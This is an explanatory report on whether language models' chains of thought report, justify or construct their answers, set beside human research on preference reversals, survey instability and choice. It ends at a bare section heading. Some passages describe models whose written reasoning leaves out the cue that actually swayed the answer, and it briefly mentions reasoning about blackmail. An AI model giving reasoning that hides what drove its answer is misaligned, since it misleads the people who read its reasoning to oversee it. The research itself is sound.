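# Do language models reveal or construct their answers when they reason? What research on human preferences, self-perception and choice blindness suggests

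## What does it mean to say that reasoning reveals or creates an answer?

Many current large language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The chain of thought may describe how the model reached its answer, as readers tend to assume. It may also be a justification for an answer the model already had before it started writing, or writing the reasoning may have produced the answer. Psychologists have long argued over the same possibilities in people, who do not always have a preference before someone asks and do not always know why they chose as they did.

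A puzzle from early 2026 illustrates the difference. A user wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) put the question to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 20 times with no further instructions and never got the right answer. When Jo had the same model set out the situation, task, action and result before concluding, it recommended driving in 85% of trials.

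Either "drive" or "walk" could be the answer the model believes. "Drive" is correct, but that does not show that the model held it before reasoning. The model says "walk" when nobody interferes, which is some reason to think it believes that instead. Nothing stopped the model from giving reasons in the first condition, though, so its reply there was not quite a direct answer. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces replies from two other models, Gemini and DeepSeek, to a 50-metre version of the question, and both argue for walking at some length after giving their answer. Jo mainly changed whether the reasons came before or after the answer. Supplying facts instead, such as where the car was parked, raised the success rate only to 30%, so missing information was not the main problem.

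### One token at a time

When IBM Think interviewed Chris Hay of IBM about the puzzle, he started from the fact that "LLMs are next token prediction models". A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The weights are billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model writes. Software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The model produces both its reasoning and its answer this way, so by the time it reaches the answer, its input includes its own reasoning as well as the user's question.

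Reasoning that appears before an answer does not necessarily cause it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual layout as a context, then a series of reasoning sentences, then an answer, but its title suggests that the model may decide before it writes the reasoning.

In this report, a stored answer is a verdict that the question alone already fixes, before the model writes any reasoning. Having the relevant knowledge is not enough. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) separates dispositional beliefs, which a network would hold in its weights and which are mostly inactive, from occurrent beliefs, which are active in the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text (its activations). Sonnet 4.5 very probably had it somewhere in its weights that a car wash can only wash a car that is there,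 but that fact is an ingredient of the answer, not a stored answer.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, give "believes" a testable meaning. They ask whether a single hidden number lets an observer predict a model's replies to 16 prompts about the same case, such as whether a patient has kidney disease. For the most capable models, it predicts the replies quite well. The walk-or-drive pair fits this standard poorly, because no single number predicts both replies. But Smolin and Wilder also distinguish the model, meaning the weights, from an instance, meaning the weights plus a particular text. "Walk" and "drive" come from two instances, and each may have a belief that the other lacks.

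### Reporting, justifying, constructing

Under the *reporting* hypothesis, the question alone determines the answer, and the reasoning text states how the model reached it. When the model reads the car wash question, it registers that the car must travel, chooses driving, and then writes that down.

On the *justifying* hypothesis, the question again fixes the answer, but the model writes its reasoning to fit that answer. The short distance leads it to choose walking, and it then lists drawbacks of short drives. Researchers can produce this behaviour deliberately. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examines models that receive a question with its answer and have to write the reasoning that supposedly leads there. The intuitive remedy, which the paper calls semantic suppression, made the reasoning depend more on the given answer.

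Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, use "post-hoc reasoning" for any case in which the answer is in place before the chain of thought begins. The term covers text that reports how the answer was reached as well as text that justifies it. Text written after a decision can still describe it correctly, just as a judge can write an honest opinion a week after deciding a case. Post-hoc reasoning can therefore be faithful, where faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning gives the factors that actually produced the answer.

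The *constructing* hypothesis is that the question leaves the answer open and the reasoning text produces it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Models were shown a record of 64 coin tosses and asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred. In three smaller models the estimate barely tracked the record, with slopes between 0.02 and 0.32, where 1 would mean tracking it fully. When one of these models, Qwen3-8B, first counted the heads in writing, its slope rose to 0.96. When a reasoning step stated the counts first, the answer followed them even if they were wrong. Yet a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 0.97 with no written count. So one model can need to construct its answer in writing when another does not, even for the same question, and it makes little sense to ask which hypothesis is true of chains of thought in general.

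### A sum over chains

Because software draws each token by chance, a model asked the same question twice will usually write two different chains. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore treat a reasoning model as a distribution over possible chains, of which any transcript is one sample. Write q for the question, c for a chain of thought and a for an answer. Then

P(a|q) = Σ P(c|q) × P(a|q,c), with the sum running over all chains c.

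The overall probability of an answer is the sum, over all chains, of how often the model writes each chain multiplied by how often that chain ends in the answer.

Suppose that 60% of a model's reasoning chains on a yes-or-no question lean towards yes, and 95% of those end in yes. The other 40% lean towards no, and only 10% of those end in yes. The overall probability of yes is then 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61, or 61%. Someone who read only one transcript would not guess this figure, because they would see a chain leaning clearly one way and, most likely, an answer that matched.

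The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds under all three hypotheses. Imagine a second model that says yes 61% of the time regardless of which chain it has just written. Its total is also 61%, so counting final answers can't distinguish it from the first model. The two differ in the second factor, P(a|q,c), which ranges from 10% to 95% in the first model and is constant in the second. The formula also doesn't determine the direct answer, which is a separate quantity. The first model might say yes only 20% of the time when it has to answer at once.

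Before the software samples the first token of reasoning, the model's internal state depends only on the weights and the question, so it is the same on every run, apart from small numerical differences. If some runs end in a firm yes and others in a firm no, the weights and the question set at most the odds of each answer, and the sampling during reasoning determined which answer each run reached. But the whole chain need not be constructing the answer, since the model could settle on one in its second sentence and spend the next thirty justifying it.

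Smolin and Wilder measured something close to the second factor. They had two models, Gemma 12B and DeepSeek 3.2, write several chains of reasoning about the same case without committing to a number, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each chain. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case was associated with differences between chains. The other half was variation among answers given after the same chain, so this does not mean that half of the answer was stored. Answers given after one chain usually still helped predict answers given after another, though, so something did carry over from the question.

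### Remove it, replace it, resample it

The hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter interferes with c.

| Hypothesis | Remove the chain | Replace it with a chain for the opposite answer | Resample the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Answer stays | Answer stays, against the text | Same answer, and the same grounds keep coming up |
| Justifying | Answer stays | Answer stays, against the text | Same answer, but the grounds may change |
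| Constructing | Answer reverts to whatever the question alone yields | Answer follows the new text | Answer varies with the chain |

The first two rows are almost identical, which is a limitation. Removing or replacing the text can show whether it mattered, but if it did not, these tests cannot show whether it was true. An experimenter has to change the factor given in the text to test that. Suppose a model says "drive, because the car must be there". The experimenter could then tell it that the car is already at the car wash. If the answer depended on the stated reason, it should change to walking.

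Removing the reasoning lowers accuracy much more on some kinds of question than on others. Cox and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, got 65.4% of logical deduction problems right without reasoning and 89.6% with it. On spotting anachronisms, the figures were 87.4% and 87.8%. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut chains of reasoning short and made the model answer immediately. They also found that the answer tends to be available early on recall questions and to emerge during the reasoning on hard ones.

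But removing a chain also removes computation, because each token the model writes gives it another round of computation, regardless of the token's content. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reports on small models trained on maths problems paired with worked solutions to unrelated problems. These models never wrote a valid solution, but they still correctly answered 82% of problems similar to those in their training. A correct answer after a chain is therefore weak evidence that the steps in the chain led to it.

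Replacement avoids that difficulty but has another. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) argues that if injecting a hint into the reasoning changes the answer, the text has causal force; if the answer stays the same, the text "may be decorative". The "may" is warranted, because a model that keeps its answer may simply be discounting text it didn't write. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences, or sentences from other models, into chains of reasoning about whether to blackmail someone, the decisions hardly changed. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had generated at that point had a much larger effect.

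In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) also examined the model's internal activations. They inserted flawed steps into Qwen 3-4B's reasoning about whether requests were safe. Errors that made the final answer wrong also caused a lasting shift in the activations, while the shift soon faded when the answer stayed right. They caution that passing such a test does not prove that the model relied on the text alone.

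A model's answer can fail to match its written reasoning even when no one has tampered with the text. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) retested the car wash problem on a newer model, Sonnet 4.6, which answered correctly in all 100 trials when the reasoning instructions were used alone, but in only six of 20 when they were part of one longer prompt. Seven of those 20 replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of the seven then recommended driving. A pattern-matching script scored the replies, so the counts may be slightly off, but a reply that states the decisive fact and then fails to use it doesn't fit neatly with any of the three hypotheses.

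### Three claims about people

Research on human choice includes three claims that are easy to confuse. Construction means that a preference did not exist until someone asked for it. The best-known evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one bet but put a higher price on another. Self-perception means that people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as an outside observer would. Confabulation means that the reason a person gives, even if sincere, was not the cause or rests on invented facts. For example, people will defend a choice that an experimenter has secretly swapped.

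Any of these can hold without the other two. A diner who has never thought about fennel is asked to rate a fennel salad. She weighs the crunch against the aniseed, arrives at six out of ten, and says so. She has constructed a preference and explained it correctly without consulting her past behaviour. A man notices that he has booked the window seat on every flight for ten years and concludes that he must like window seats. That is self-perception, but he already liked them, and his account of how he knows is true. A shopper buys a coffee because her mother bought it, but says she buys it for the taste. Her explanation is wrong, but her preference is old and she did not infer it from anything.

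Construction in people corresponds to the constructing hypothesis, and confabulation is closest to the justifying hypothesis. Self-perception is harder to place. It would mean that a model treats its earlier text as evidence of what its author thinks. For example, the chain contains "I lean towards yes", and the model then answers yes because such an author would go on to say that. If the question had left the answer open, the model is constructing its answer. If the earlier sentence came from a stable disposition, reading it back is closer to reporting. No particular finding corresponds to the reporting hypothesis, which is what most people assume about themselves.

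The matches are loose, because confabulation can also accompany a constructed answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a remark that a professor favoured one option, which was wrong. They took reasoning chains that ended in the professor's option without mentioning him, and moved their opening sentences to a prompt that didn't mention the professor. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model chose his option. So the text helped produce the answer but left out the remark that had influenced the reasoning.

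*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) also compares models' explanations with human ones, and calls this "a speculative analogy". The analogy does seem speculative where mechanisms are concerned. But the three distinctions still apply to models, because they concern when an answer arose, what evidence it was based on and what caused it. An experimenter can investigate these in a system that works nothing like a brain.

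### When there is nothing to find

The car wash question has a right answer, so if the reasoning constructed "drive", it also discovered what the user had to do. That answer is no worse because the model didn't hold it beforehand. The same is true of counting heads, or of working out 17 × 24 on paper without having 408 in mind at the start.

This defence may not apply to questions of taste or value. If someone asks which of two poems is lovelier, an answer could be right mainly by matching the preference of whoever gives it. If they had no preference beforehand, the reasoning created one, and different reasoning might have created another. The answer can then be thoughtful and consistent without reporting a preference that already existed.

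Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral scenarios, with the provider's reasoning setting off (or, for one model, at its minimum) and then on. The yes-or-no verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and in up to 9% for the others. The ethical theory that the model named as its basis changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios. This is only tentative evidence that models store their verdicts while their justifications can change. Claude spent an average of 33 tokens on reasoning, barely two sentences, so the study hardly tested whether reasoning would change its answers. Many of the scenarios are also textbook cases such as the runaway trolley, and Madur points out that the models may have memorised the usual verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that verdicts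 were much less stable when it altered the cases put to four reasoning models, flipping between 17% and 23% of the time.

If flips like these occurred on a factual question, one of the two answers would be wrong. On a moral question, it is hard to say whether either is wrong. Madur treats a verdict as inconsistent if it changes with the social position of the person described, and finds less of this inconsistency with reasoning switched on. In one example, DeepSeek-V3.1, answering without reasoning, excused a supermarket theft by an unemployed parent whose children had gone two days without food, but condemned one by a middle-class professional who was "simply not paying". Many people would agree with both verdicts.

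## How do people build a preference when asked for one?

Nobody can check an answer about taste against the facts, but a researcher can ask for the same preference in two ways and compare the answers. If people simply look up their preferences, the two answers should agree, apart from occasional mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) made this kind of comparison with pairs of bets in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, and found the preference reversal.

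### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In one pair, the first bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. Lichtenstein and Slovic called this kind a P bet, for its high probability of winning. The second, which they called a $ bet, gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The expected value, or average result over many plays, is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95 for the P bet and 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94 for the $ bet, so the two are almost equal.

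In the first experiment, which involved no actual gambling, 173 male undergraduates saw the bets in pairs and picked the one in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the same bets one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket to play it and named the lowest price they would sell the ticket for.

The students chose the P bet 51% of the time. In 83% of those cases, they then asked more for the $ bet. They made the opposite reversal, choosing the $ bet but asking more for the P bet, in only 6% of their $ choices. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed every time they chose a P bet. They rated the strength of their preferences at 2.94 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4, and just as high for the choices they later contradicted, so they didn't seem indifferent.

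Careless answers would produce some reversals, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what carelessness alone could do. Suppose there is a probability p that a student truly prefers the P bet, and the true preference is the same in both tasks. Suppose also that students give the wrong answer at one fixed rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which choice and price both favour the P bet, and d the share in which both favour the $ bet. Let b be the share in which the student chooses P but prices $ higher, and c the share with the opposite reversal. The two error rates then cancel out, which leaves

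p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / (a + d − b − c).

The left side can never exceed 0.25, its value when p is one half. The right side is about 0.29 in the first experiment and also above 0.25 in the other two. No value of p fits, so this simple kind of carelessness can't explain the results.

The third experiment used real money. Fourteen students each made every decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers, and a roulette wheel settled the bets. To sell a bet, a student named a price, and the wheel then generated an offer. The student received the offer if it was at least as high as the price, and otherwise played the bet. A student who misstated the bet's value might miss a good offer or sell too cheaply, so the best policy was to name what the bet was really worth. Reversals still followed 56% of P choices, compared with 11% of $ choices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference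 in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas, even for bets that lose money on average.

Lichtenstein and Slovic afterwards tried to talk eleven of the fourteen students out of their reversals, and nine changed at least one answer. They also released part of an interview with a student who changed none. He had chosen the near-certain bet three times and priced it at 400 points each time, while pricing the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Lichtenstein showed him that he could be used as a money pump. His answers implied that he would pay 550 points for the long shot, swap it for the near-certain bet, which he liked better, and sell that for 401. He would again own neither bet, but would be 149 points poorer. He saw the problem at once, but he didn't want to cut his price for the long shot to 399, because it was worth more than that to him, and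 he didn't think he would be happier playing it.

A readout is any procedure for finding out what someone believes or prefers. This student's two readouts each gave fairly steady answers, and he stood by both answers, so repeating either readout alone would never have exposed the conflict between them.

Economists had good reason to hope the effect would disappear. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) wrote that, taken at face value, the findings suggest that no optimisation of any sort lies behind even the simplest human choices. They described their own experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They paid students real money, let them say they had no preference between bets, and sometimes asked for a bet's cash equivalent without mentioning a sale, in case the word "sell" made people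 haggle. The reversals survived these changes (Collins and James, 2015). Real payments seemed to make them more common, although later economists have questioned the measure behind that conclusion.

### Why the two tasks disagree

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. The P bet needs only a small adjustment because winning is almost certain, but the $ bet needs a large one, so it ends up overpriced. People have no such starting point when they choose between two bets.

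Their second experiment, which had 49 pairs of bets, supports the idea that people use different information when choosing and when pricing. The larger the possible loss on the $ bet compared with the P bet, the more students chose the P bet (a correlation of 0.82 across pairs), but this difference had no effect on prices. The ratio between the two possible winnings was correlated with prices (0.55) but hardly at all with choices.

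According to scale compatibility, the first of the two main explanations, people give more weight to information in the same units as the answer they have to produce. When they price a bet, the winnings are already in dollars, but they have to translate the probability. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* (1990) that reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots with large prizes, and that scale compatibility explains this overpricing.

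The second explanation, prominence, is that people who have to choose lean towards the option that is better on the attribute they consider most important, perhaps because this is easy to justify. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) asked people to choose between two road safety programmes. One would leave 500 casualties a year and cost $55 million, and the other would leave 570 and cost $12 million. About two-thirds chose the programme with fewer casualties. Other people saw the same programmes with one cost missing and had to fill in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who writes $40 million for the safer programme implies that it isn't worth $55 million. By this method, only about 4% favoured the safer programme.

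Both explanations could be true. Scale compatibility could raise the price people put on the $ bet, while prominence could lead them to choose the P bet if they think the chance of winning matters most.

A framing effect occurs when people's choices change because the options are described differently. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked people to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600. When people were told that one programme would save 200 for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they were told instead that 400 would die under the same programme, 78% preferred the gamble. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples in 2014 and found the effect again, though smaller.

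Slovic concluded in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often don't already have a complete ranking of the options. They put a preference together when someone asks, and the method of asking helps to determine what it is. On this view, neither the choice nor the price reveals a true preference that the other distorts.

### Answering from whatever comes to mind

Survey results give little evidence that people have firmer views on political questions than on the price of a gamble, even though they hear about politics all the time. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) examines interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in January and June 1980, including one about getting along with Russia and another about cutting government services. Only around half gave the same answer both times, when chance alone would have produced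 about 30%.

Two explanations for this instability already existed. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no opinion on such matters and pick an answer almost at random to be polite. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. His critics replied that people have stable attitudes, but that vague survey questions measure them badly.

Zaller and Feldman thought neither explanation fit someone like Vincent Sartori, whom Jennifer Hochschild interviewed for her book *What's Fair?* (1981). Sartori had plenty of opinions, but they conflicted. He believed most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at "welfare cheats" who refused to work, and he could not decide whether the government should guarantee everyone an income.

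In Zaller and Feldman's model, most people have reasons for favouring each side of most issues, which the model calls considerations. A question brings some of these to mind, especially any that recent events or earlier questions have made salient, and people answer on that basis. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. Another group was first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most of them favoured, and 73% of that group would let the Russians in. Presumably the first question made people think about fairness, which they already cared about but had not been applying to the issue.

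In a simple version of the model, 60% of a woman's considerations favour a policy and 40% count against it. Each time a pollster asks, she draws a few at random and goes with the majority. With one draw, she says "for" 60% of the time. With three, she says "for" 64.8% of the time, when either all three are favourable (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). If p is her chance of saying "for", her chance of giving the same answer in two separate interviews is p² + (1 − p)².

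| Considerations sampled | Chance of saying "for" | Chance of the same answer twice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 52% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 54% |
| 9 | 73% | 61% |
| 101 | 98% | 96% |

She has no stored answer in any of these cases, but if she thinks of 101 considerations, she will answer so consistently that she seems to have a firm conviction. Consistency alone therefore doesn't show that a preference was stored. Inconsistency doesn't show that one was missing either, because someone with a settled opinion who misreads the question 27% of the time will give the same pattern of answers as the woman does when she samples nine considerations.

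Her answers aren't arbitrary, though. The 60–40 mix existed before the interview, and a pollster who knew it could predict her answers fairly well. But suppose an earlier question brings the drawbacks to mind, so that only 45% of her draws are favourable. She now says "for" 45% of the time after one draw and only 38% of the time after nine. Thinking for longer has made her answer depend more on what the earlier question brought to mind. Real deliberation can also change the mix, and in some experiments people who analysed their reasons reached a different judgment.

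The model doesn't fit every attitude. Zaller later acknowledged that the fuller version in his 1992 book overlooks some that are harder to shape.

### The order in which considerations arrive

In query theory, which Johnson, Häubl and Keinan set out in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007), a person's preference depends on the order of their thoughts, which random sampling ignores. They were trying to explain a well-known result with coffee mugs. Some people receive a mug that they can sell, and others choose between a mug and various amounts of cash. Sellers typically ask for at least twice as much as choosers think a mug is worth. The usual explanation is that people dislike losing something more than they like gaining it.

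Johnson and colleagues proposed instead that people work out a value by asking themselves a series of questions. A seller first considers reasons to keep the mug and then reasons to prefer the money, while a chooser does the reverse. Recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to recall, so people come up with more and better reasons for the question they consider first.

The researchers first had sellers and choosers type out their thoughts. The two groups listed different considerations in a different order, and these lists predicted the prices. But people who already value a mug highly might simply think of nice things about it first, so the researchers controlled the order in the key experiment. Some participants had to list their reasons in the order natural to their role, and others in the opposite order. Sellers asked for more than choosers when both used the natural order,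 as usual, but the gap disappeared when they used the opposite order. Changing the order also produced a similar gap between people who did not own a mug.

This is good evidence that the order of thoughts can affect a valuation, since the mug and each person's role stayed the same. However, telling people to start with the good points might also hint at the answer the experimenter wants. Weber and colleagues (2007) found a similar result with gift certificates. People were more impatient when deciding whether to delay a certificate than when deciding whether to speed one up, and reversing the order of their reasons removed the difference. Johnson co-wrote that paper too, so it isn't an independent replication. Query theory is about retrieving things from memory, so it makes no direct prediction about Lichtenstein and Slovic's bets, where all the relevant information was on the page.

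### Is there a preference underneath?

Perhaps the most extreme evidence that people construct preferences comes from *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec. They had business students write down the last two digits of their social security number as a price and say whether they would pay it for each of several products. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Although an irrelevant number had influenced the overall level of their prices, the students were coherent about how products compared, and nearly everyone valued the keyboard above a trackball and a fine wine above an ordinary one.

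An economist who saw only the orderly comparisons might conclude that the prices came from stable underlying values. The size of the anchoring effect is unclear. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated another experiment from the same paper, in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect.

In 1979, Charles Plott tried to make preference reversals disappear and failed. He later proposed the discovered-preference hypothesis (1996), according to which people act on impulse when a decision is unfamiliar, then discover what they want with practice, feedback and something at stake. If he is right, preference reversals are mistakes that beginners make.

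Cox and Grether (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested incentives, repetition and feedback both in markets and outside them. Collins and James report that they made reversals less common. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the remaining reversals went equally often in both directions, as random mistakes would. Plott's hypothesis predicts this, but the result does not establish that the preferences existed from the start. Practice could also create a stable preference, because traders in a market see prices that other people have set, and people sometimes change their attitudes to match what they have already done.

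Itamar Simonson (2008) made a version of the objection that does not depend on practice. He argued that people have inherent preferences, or dispositions to like or dislike things, including things they have never come across. Someone who has never tried a durian may already be disposed to hate it. Her first bite would reveal that disposition, even though she would have had to make up an answer if asked the day before. Simonson also thought researchers had exaggerated the role of construction by relying on awkward trade-offs between options, where inherent preferences offer little guidance.

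This seems right, but a disposition to dislike durian is not a price for a durian, or a ranking of durian against a concert ticket. Baruch Fischhoff had already suggested in 1991 that people's values lie on a range. At one end, they have a settled answer to almost any question, and the researcher only has to ask clearly. At the other, they have a few basic values and must work out everything else. If that is correct, we can't infer how people choose their friends from how they choose between bets with carefully matched expected values.

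A more technical objection is that the evidence never ruled out stable preferences. When Lichtenstein and Slovic tested for carelessness, they assumed that everyone made errors at the same rates. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, let people differ in what they prefer and in how noisily they express it. Under their weakest assumptions, someone with a stable preference only has to favour the same bet more than half the time with each method.

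In a hypothetical group, half the people prefer the P bet and half prefer the $ bet. Those who prefer the P bet choose it 90% of the time but price it higher only 55% of the time. Those who prefer the $ bet choose the P bet 45% of the time and price the P bet higher 5% of the time. If errors in the two tasks are independent, the group will choose P and price $ higher in about 42% of cases and do the opposite in about 4%, even though nobody's preference changes. Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment found 42.5% and 3%. However, half of the hypothetical group choose between the bets almost at random, which is hard to reconcile with the strong preferences that the real students reported.

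O'Donoghue and colleagues reanalyzed 323 earlier experiments. Even under their strictest assumptions, the results were statistically incompatible with stable preferences in only 20%, partly because such data make a weak test. They then used newer data, in which the same people had both chosen and priced, and added the assumption that preferences and errors follow normal distributions. This time they rejected stability in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. But choices were more cautious than prices in only about half of the groups, so the traditional description of the effect may be wrong even if preferences depend on the method. They also point out that a rejection could mean only that one of the added assumptions is false.

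Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, attribute reversals to differences in how hard options are to compare, even when people have a single underlying preference. People price a near-certain $4 accurately because it is easy to compare with cash. A one-in-three chance of $16 is hard to compare with cash, so people choosing from a list of prices tend towards the middle, which is too high for a long shot. If this is right, valuing the bets in a different unit should remove the gap between choices and valuations. When Shubatt and Yang asked people what probability of winning a fixed prize would be as good as each bet, the overall gap disappeared.

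Scale compatibility also predicts a change, though, because people who answer with a probability should give more weight to probabilities. So the experiment confirms that the unit of the answer affects the result, but it doesn't settle whether people had a single underlying preference. Even if they did, someone who saw only the prices would have misjudged it.

### Ratings without preferences behind them

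Developers train many language models partly on human ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some of these ratings don't reflect any preference. They distinguish genuine preferences from constructed ones, which depend on what the rater happens to notice, and from non-attitudes, which contain no information about the rater's values. They also distinguish ratings caused by measurement problems, such as a rater misunderstanding the task.

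Their main method is to check whether a rating stays the same when they make changes that shouldn't matter, such as asking again later, rewording the item or reversing the order. A genuine preference should also predict what the person does and fit with their related attitudes. These last two checks are valuable because a constructed answer can be very stable, as with the woman who thinks of 101 considerations. If two raters mean different things by "helpful" but each sticks to one meaning, none of the consistency checks will detect the difference.

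Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM, a collection of ratings on a 100-point scale, in which a rater scored an identical exchange more than once and the scores differed by at least 15 points. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers count this as a non-attitude, because a greeting gives a person almost nothing to have a preference about. Another rater gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers count this as a constructed preference, because the same reply could seem balanced on one day and evasive on another. They classified 57% of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

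These are percentages of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The distinction also rests partly on the researchers' own view of which topics people could care about, so their finding that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude follows largely from their definition. Either a careless rater or one with no opinion could have given the three scores for "Hello".

People's answers also changed with the wording of the question. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, raters judged how harmful requests were. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for a way to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. Across pairs of requests with equivalent meanings, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

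In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters scored requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average, so the inconsistencies didn't cancel out over many raters as random ones would tend to. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether a model trained on the remaining ratings would be any better.

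## Are language models' preferences also built when they are asked?

Inconsistent ratings can still produce a consistent model, because training combines the judgments of many people and the model has already learned to predict an enormous amount of other text. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue that large models have acquired preferences that are consistent with one another across hundreds of unrelated choices. If they are right, asking a model what it prefers reveals a preference it already had.

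### Fitting a utility function to a model

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. They showed a model two of these at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B", so it wrote no reasoning before answering. They presented each pair in both orders and, in most experiments, ran each prompt ten times. If a model chose the kayak in 14 of 20 runs, for example, that counted as a 70% preference for the kayak.

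There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, so an algorithm picked the ones that were likely to be most informative. The researchers then fitted a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how strongly the model favours it. They used a version that goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, in which utilities vary a little from one occasion to the next:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)).

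Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. Suppose the kayak has an average utility of 1, a pet parrot has 0, and both have a variance of 1. The model should choose the kayak Φ(0.71) = 76% of the time.

This function can fail to fit a model's choices, because it has only one average and one variance per outcome to account for thousands of choices, including some that the researchers held back. Across 23 models, it predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible results are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples.

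The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also changed little when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options. In larger models, a probe could predict an outcome's utility from the model's activations as the model read about that outcome alone. This suggests that at least some of the information was present without a comparison between two options.

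These results are hard to explain if models choose at random, but they don't show that a model would rank the outcomes the same way if asked differently. Almost all the evidence comes from one kind of question, and the students in *Coherent Arbitrariness* also compared products sensibly even though an irrelevant number influenced the prices they would pay. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, so their open answers are related to the fitted utilities, but with many exceptions.

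The order of the options also mattered in some cases. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that "always pick A" is a strategy the model has learned for expressing indifference. Averaging the two orders turns these answers into a 50–50 preference, which made the utility function fit better.

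A simpler explanation is that the model has a constant bias towards "A", which only matters when the options are close. If the bias added 2 to the log-odds of choosing the first option, the model would choose it 88% of the time when the two were equally good. If one option were better by 5 on the same scale, the model would choose it at least 95% of the time in either position. Either way, the preference between $10,000 and a car seems real, but a single question about $3,000 would have produced a confident answer that depended only on which option came first.

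The models in this study, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, date from 2023 and 2024, so the study can't show how newer models behave, particularly when they reason before answering.

### Letting the model decline to choose

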